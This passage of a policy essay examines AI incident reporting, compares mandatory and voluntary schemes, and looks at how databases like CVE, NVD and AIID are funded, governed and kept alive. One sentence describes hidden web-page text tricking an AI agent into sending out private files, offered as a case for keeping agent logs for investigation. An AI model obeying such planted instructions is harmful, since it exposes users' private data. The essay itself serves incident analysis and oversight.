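His diagnosis is convincing, but the advice to companies would do little for a federation. It would make products safer but keep the evidence inside each company, so another company could still repeat the same mistake. The advice to governments is more practical, and Europe's new duty to report exploited vulnerabilities is already a step in that direction. But starting with security would leave out a great deal, including the warehouse accident, the Dutch benefits scandal and the chatbot self-harm cases, none of which involved an attacker. If governments never moved on to the second stage, they would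 have good records of only a minority of the harm.

### The case for mandatory reporting

Dixon and Frase want governments to go further from the beginning. They propose three channels: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public. Like McGregor, they call their plan "federated", but in theirs a central authority sets minimum requirements that every agency has to follow, whereas McGregor hoped that independent groups would choose to share.

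Their argument rests on other industries. US healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport has boards that investigate accidents and recommend changes. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards compulsory reporting in selected areas. The cybersecurity example is a problem for McGregor's side, because it suggests that even the field where sharing is easiest eventually needed a legal duty to report.

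Public reports would still be needed because companies don't see every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of the harms that AI databases record, such as a wrongful accusation by an agency using the software, might never appear in a developer's logs.

Confidential reports, however, can contain evidence that no journalist could get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an AI agent fails: its activity logs, written reasoning, instructions and details of the tools it used. Public databases usually have none of these. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private files, investigators may be able to use the logs to find the exact sentence it obeyed.

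The strongest objection to compulsory reporting is that a company can comply without being helpful. It can file a vague, two-sentence report on the last permitted day, after its lawyers have removed anything that might matter in court. The Commission tries to reassure companies that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But this does little to reassure a company facing an American lawsuit, where the reported facts matter more than whether the company admitted fault.

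The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal reporting hub, probably at NIST, where only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. This confidentiality would make companies worry less about competitors, but a court might still order them to hand over their own copies of those details.

US aviation law is a more promising model. It keeps the accident investigation board's reports out of lawsuits for damages but lets both sides gather evidence of the facts. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's written analysis of an incident but not its logs. Victims would keep the evidence they need to sue, and engineers could write down what they think went wrong. Lawmakers would have to define the protected analysis narrowly to stop companies from using it to shield other embarrassing information.

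McGregor's view and the hybrid plan conflict less than they seem to, because a government can start with security and still require reports of deaths. Compulsory reporting adds the most and takes the least work for the rarest and most serious harms, since few companies would have to file and officials could read every report. Governments should also publish a short entry for each report after a delay, with its identifier, country, month, type of system and type of harm. If so few companies are involved that these details would identify one, officials could wait longer or name a broader region. Public databases could then link to the entry, so that the caller's death in Belgium would be counted only once.

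## Who runs and pays for a database over decades

A link between a regulator's file and a public incident record works only while somebody keeps the record online, and they may have to do so for decades. CVE has been running since 1999, and courts may still be settling the facts of some 2026 incidents in the 2030s.

Running a database costs money every year, and the cost rises with the number of reports:

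*yearly cost = fixed costs + reports × cost per report*

Suppose an AI incident database receives 10,000 reports a year. It pays two editors $100,000 each, or $20 per report, and spends another $100,000 on software, hosting and administration. A foundation gives it $900,000 for three years, which covers its costs if the number of reports stays the same. If reports grow by 30% a year, the costs are $300,000, $360,000 and $438,000, and the money runs out about halfway through the third year. If the managers spend only $300,000 each year, the editors can handle 59% of the third year's reports.

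Automation lowers the cost per report, but a fixed grant then runs into the same problem at a higher volume.

### What the US databases cost

The NVD's budget rose from $1.02 million in 2015 to $6.07 million in 2019, according to figures Jericho obtained under the US freedom of information law. Even so, the NVD's analysts had almost no spare capacity by 2023.

The figure of 21 NVD analysts comes from Just Security and is unconfirmed but plausible. The 2019 budget works out to about $289,000 per analyst, which is reasonable if it also covers management, software and overheads. The comparison is loose because the budget is several years older than the staffing figure.

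If the NVD still had its 2019 budget in 2025, each of the 42,000 records it enriched that year cost about $144. At that cost per record, enriching every new record would take nearly $30 million a year if records kept arriving at November 2026's rate. Just Security asks Congress for an increase in the tens of millions, tied to the number of CVE records, so its request is about the right size. Tying the money to volume is the stronger part of the proposal, because a single increase would soon be too small again.

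CVE's costs are harder to establish. MITRE received just under $5 million in 2004 for CVE and two other projects combined. By 2025 it had a contract worth $57.8 million, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*, but that figure covers the whole contract, not a single year.

Jericho thinks both programmes are generously funded, and estimates that each gets five to ten times as much as most commercial databases. He has worked on commercial databases himself, and they can choose to cover only what their customers will pay for. Still, his comparison suggests that a bigger budget doesn't guarantee better records.

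CVE has also kept publishing through the surge of 2026, while the NVD could no longer enrich every record. This is in large part because CNAs write CVE records at their own expense, whereas NIST pays for its analysts' time. The CVE arrangement shifts the cost to other organisations but doesn't remove it. In minutes of a discussion about sharing out more of the work, the CVE Program noted that participating organisations would need staff, goodwill and long-term resources.

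### Four kinds of owner

The main databases have four different kinds of owner:

| Form | Example | Where the money or labour comes from | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | NVD, at NIST | The US federal budget | Congress or the agency cuts it |
| Government contract | CVE, at MITRE | A contract with CISA | CISA lets the contract lapse |
| Nonprofit with volunteers | AIID | Donors and unpaid contributors | Donors or key people leave |
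| Intergovernmental body | AIM, at the OECD | Governments, with foundation support | The OECD or its funders choose other priorities |

A government agency can pay permanent staff, but it has little control over its own budget. The National Vulnerability Database's slowdown in 2024 began with a funding disruption, and its managers could not easily raise money elsewhere.

The AIID is much cheaper to run because volunteers send it links. But it relies on a few people for much of its work. If Atherton stopped searching media outside the English-speaking world, the number of incidents recorded from those countries would probably fall, and readers could mistake that for a reduction in harm.

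AIM needs the least human labour, but it depends on a commercial news platform and on language models that another company supplies. Either supplier could raise its prices or withdraw its product. AIM is also a small part of the OECD, so it could easily end while the OECD continues.

### The night CVE nearly stopped

On 15 April 2025, news broke that MITRE's contract to run CVE would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reproduced a warning letter from Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president. CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

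If the funding had stopped, the existing records would have stayed available on GitHub, but nobody would have added new ones, CPO Magazine reports. Within weeks, companies would have been missing records of thousands of new flaws.

The extension lasted only 11 months. Barsoum said in a statement to IT Brew (*CISA finds funding for Mitre’s CVE program*, 2025) that CISA had found "incremental funding", which left open what would happen in March 2026. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE identifiers so it could keep numbering flaws. Some members of the CVE Board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. They argued that a resource used worldwide should not depend on one government.

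CISA disagreed in *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* (September 2025), which claimed leadership of the programme for the agency and warned that private owners would put shareholders before national security. That objection doesn't apply to the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders. A better objection is that many of its likely donors would be software companies, which have an interest in how CVE describes their products. CISA did say it would consider more varied funding, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. The Foundation responded that CISA's plans supported the Foundation's own vision, The Record reports.

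The immediate danger passed in early 2026, when CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CVE now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, who sits on the CVE Board and co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover funds. The Foundation is reconsidering its plans and has not taken over any part of the programme.

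A protected funding line is an improvement, but it protects CVE only while CISA itself has money. The agency has lost staff and gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In October 2026, it announced the departure of Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its vulnerability work and represented it on the CVE Board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reports that she planned to start a new job in November.

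### Who controls CVE now

CISA pays for CVE and sets its direction, while MITRE runs it and makes the final decisions about operations. The CVE Board has 24 members from companies, government and elsewhere. CSO Online describes the board as largely advisory, although its members vote on rules.

The Board doesn't control the funding and can't see its terms. In May 2025, its members drew up questions for CISA about funding and governance, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). By January 2026, one member had repeatedly asked to read the contract between MITRE and CISA, and MITRE's staff again refused, according to CVE Program minutes. MITRE cites legal protections around the agreement. Without the contract, the Board can't check what level of service CISA is paying for or whether MITRE is providing it.

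*CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four areas of CISA's September 2026 plan for the CVE programme, *Establishing a Quality Era Framework*: governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests measuring, for example, how quickly the programme makes decisions, how often its systems are available and what share of records meet a quality standard. It set no targets or deadlines.

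Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, one of the experts who wanted existing measurements made public, told Starks that CISA should also explain why it chose these measures. An explanation matters for one proposed measure, how often CNAs correct records after publication, because a fall in corrections could mean either that CNAs are writing better records or that they have stopped checking old ones. The measure would be useful only alongside an audit of a random sample of records.

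Meanwhile, the Board is tightening the rules it does control. In September, it planned to make separate identifiers for separate vulnerabilities a firm requirement, according to CVE Program minutes. It also wants formal penalties for CNAs that break the rules, from retraining up to removal. The programme already has a procedure for taking back a removed CNA's unused identifiers and marking them as rejected, and in August it agreed to write this procedure down.

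Congress may decide by law who controls the CVE programme. In June, DiMolfetta reported on a proposal to add CISA's responsibility for CVE to the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

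The officials have a good point about operating rules, since the Board can change its rule on separate identifiers with a one-week vote, whereas changing a statute could take years. But that doesn't justify leaving the funding to a contract. A short law could require CISA to keep the service running and publish its performance, and leave the counting rules to the programme.

### Reform proposals and Gold Eagle

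*CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a more thorough change. It would separate numbering and listing flaws from the other work of managing them. Governments, philanthropies and industry would all contribute money, and governments outside the US would help run the programme. In October 2026, the institute answered NIST's request for ideas about the NVD with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, which proposes structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem.

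Separating the identifiers from the analysis is the most useful idea for AI databases. Assigning a number and storing a link to a source costs far less than researching a cause, so a small organisation could keep doing it in a year with little funding. Other groups could add severity ratings and causes when they had money, and the list would continue if they lost their funding.

A database with several funders can still depend on one of them. If CISA paid 80% of the costs and ten companies paid 2% each, the programme would collapse without CISA. To survive the loss of its largest funder, a database needs either a cap on each funder's share or enough savings to replace the money for a while. A database with more funders also has more people to satisfy, and some would want a say over records about themselves.

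*CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that after the 2025 scare, experts complained that CVE was a single point of failure. The US government has since added another central body, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026 for sharing and fixing software flaws found by AI (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. This more modest role makes sense because finding a flaw is now often quicker than getting it fixed, and a clearinghouse can't make thousands of companies install the repair.

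Gold Eagle is also a poor model for a lasting institution, because a later White House could drop a programme that this one started. Its records would need CVE identifiers from the beginning, so that people who relied on them could find the same flaws elsewhere if the programme ended.

### How an open database closed

The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) opened to the public in 2004 as a free, independent list of software flaws. A handful of volunteers kept it going for about a decade. It eventually got commercial support but still closed as a public service in April 2016. Jericho says this happened because people wanted the data but would not contribute time or money.

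OSVDB's terms required companies to pay for commercial use, but many used the data without paying, and the project had few ways to stop them. Its experience suggests that licence fees are a weak source of income for a group that can't afford lawyers.

OSVDB's data survived in VulnDB, a commercial product from Risk Based Security, which had supported OSVDB. Flashpoint later bought the company. The public therefore lost a free source, though paying customers kept most of what they needed.

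Nikto, a program that tests web servers, went on printing OSVDB numbers beside its findings for years after the OSVDB website shut down. Users could still trace a flaw if it also had a CVE number, but otherwise the OSVDB number was nearly useless to anyone without access to the commercial data.

Commercial owners have closed databases too. SecurityFocus ran a public database for more than a decade. During that time, Symantec bought the company and Broadcom later acquired it. The public version then closed. A new owner may see little reason to keep paying for a database it gives away.

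### What an AI database can settle in advance

An AI database should first publish a complete, dated copy of its records at least once a month, and ask two or three unrelated libraries or universities to store it. The AIID already publishes exports of its whole database. A copy preserves old records but doesn't produce new ones, which CVE's users would still have needed if its funding had lapsed in 2025. It may also leave out what a new team would need, such as the queue of unreviewed reports and the reasons for past decisions. Once a year, an outside group should try to rebuild a working database from the copy and report what is missing.

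People also need permission to use the copy. An open licence allows anyone to carry on the work without negotiating with an organisation that may no longer exist. But it also allows a competitor to sell the data and contribute nothing, and it can cover only material that the organisation owns. The AIID stores the full text of news articles, whose copyright generally belongs to the publishers. A successor might be free to reuse the AIID's summaries and labels but need permission to reuse the articles.

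The database's operator should name a successor before it runs into trouble. The CVE Foundation was announced only when the contract to run the CVE program was about to expire, too late to take over the next day. A written agreement should cover the web address, the list of identifiers, the private contact details and any unresolved disputes. The new operator should keep the old identifiers and redirect old links. If it changes the counting rules, it should give new records a different prefix so that nobody compares the two sets by accident.

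The successor might have closed, run out of money or lost interest by the time anyone needs it. The two organisations should therefore renew the agreement every year and name a second choice. For the AIID, a university library could be a sensible backup because it could keep the pages online, though it may not want to investigate incidents.

Publishing service targets would reveal a database's decline before it became a crisis. Its operators could promise to review 90% of reports within 14 days and to correct confirmed errors within a week. They could also state in advance which tasks they will drop first if reports exceed their capacity. But staff can meet a promise by changing what they count, much as NIST's new labels shrank the NVD's queue overnight, so a promise about delays should cover every report, including those that editors have set aside.

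None of these measures brings in money. User fees could, but they would shut out the schools and small hospitals that most need free data. A database could instead give away its records and charge for extras such as instant updates or technical support. Large companies might pay for these, but they would then have more influence over what the staff worked on.

A levy on AI developers is the best way to make a database's income grow with its workload. A government could set the levy each year to cover the database's costs and divide it among developers in proportion to their revenue. In the third year of the earlier example, a company with 30% of the revenue would pay $131,400 of the $438,000 cost, regardless of how many records it appeared in. Charging by the record would give companies a reason to discourage reports.

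The levy would require a law, and companies would lobby to keep the budget small. A voluntary version would be easier to start but much riskier, since a company could stop paying when it disliked an entry. Companies would have less of this leverage if a regulator collected the money and had no say over individual records. Until such a law exists, a database of this size should save about $150,000, or six months of its first-year costs. That would give the editors time to finish open corrections and hand over the records if their main funder left.
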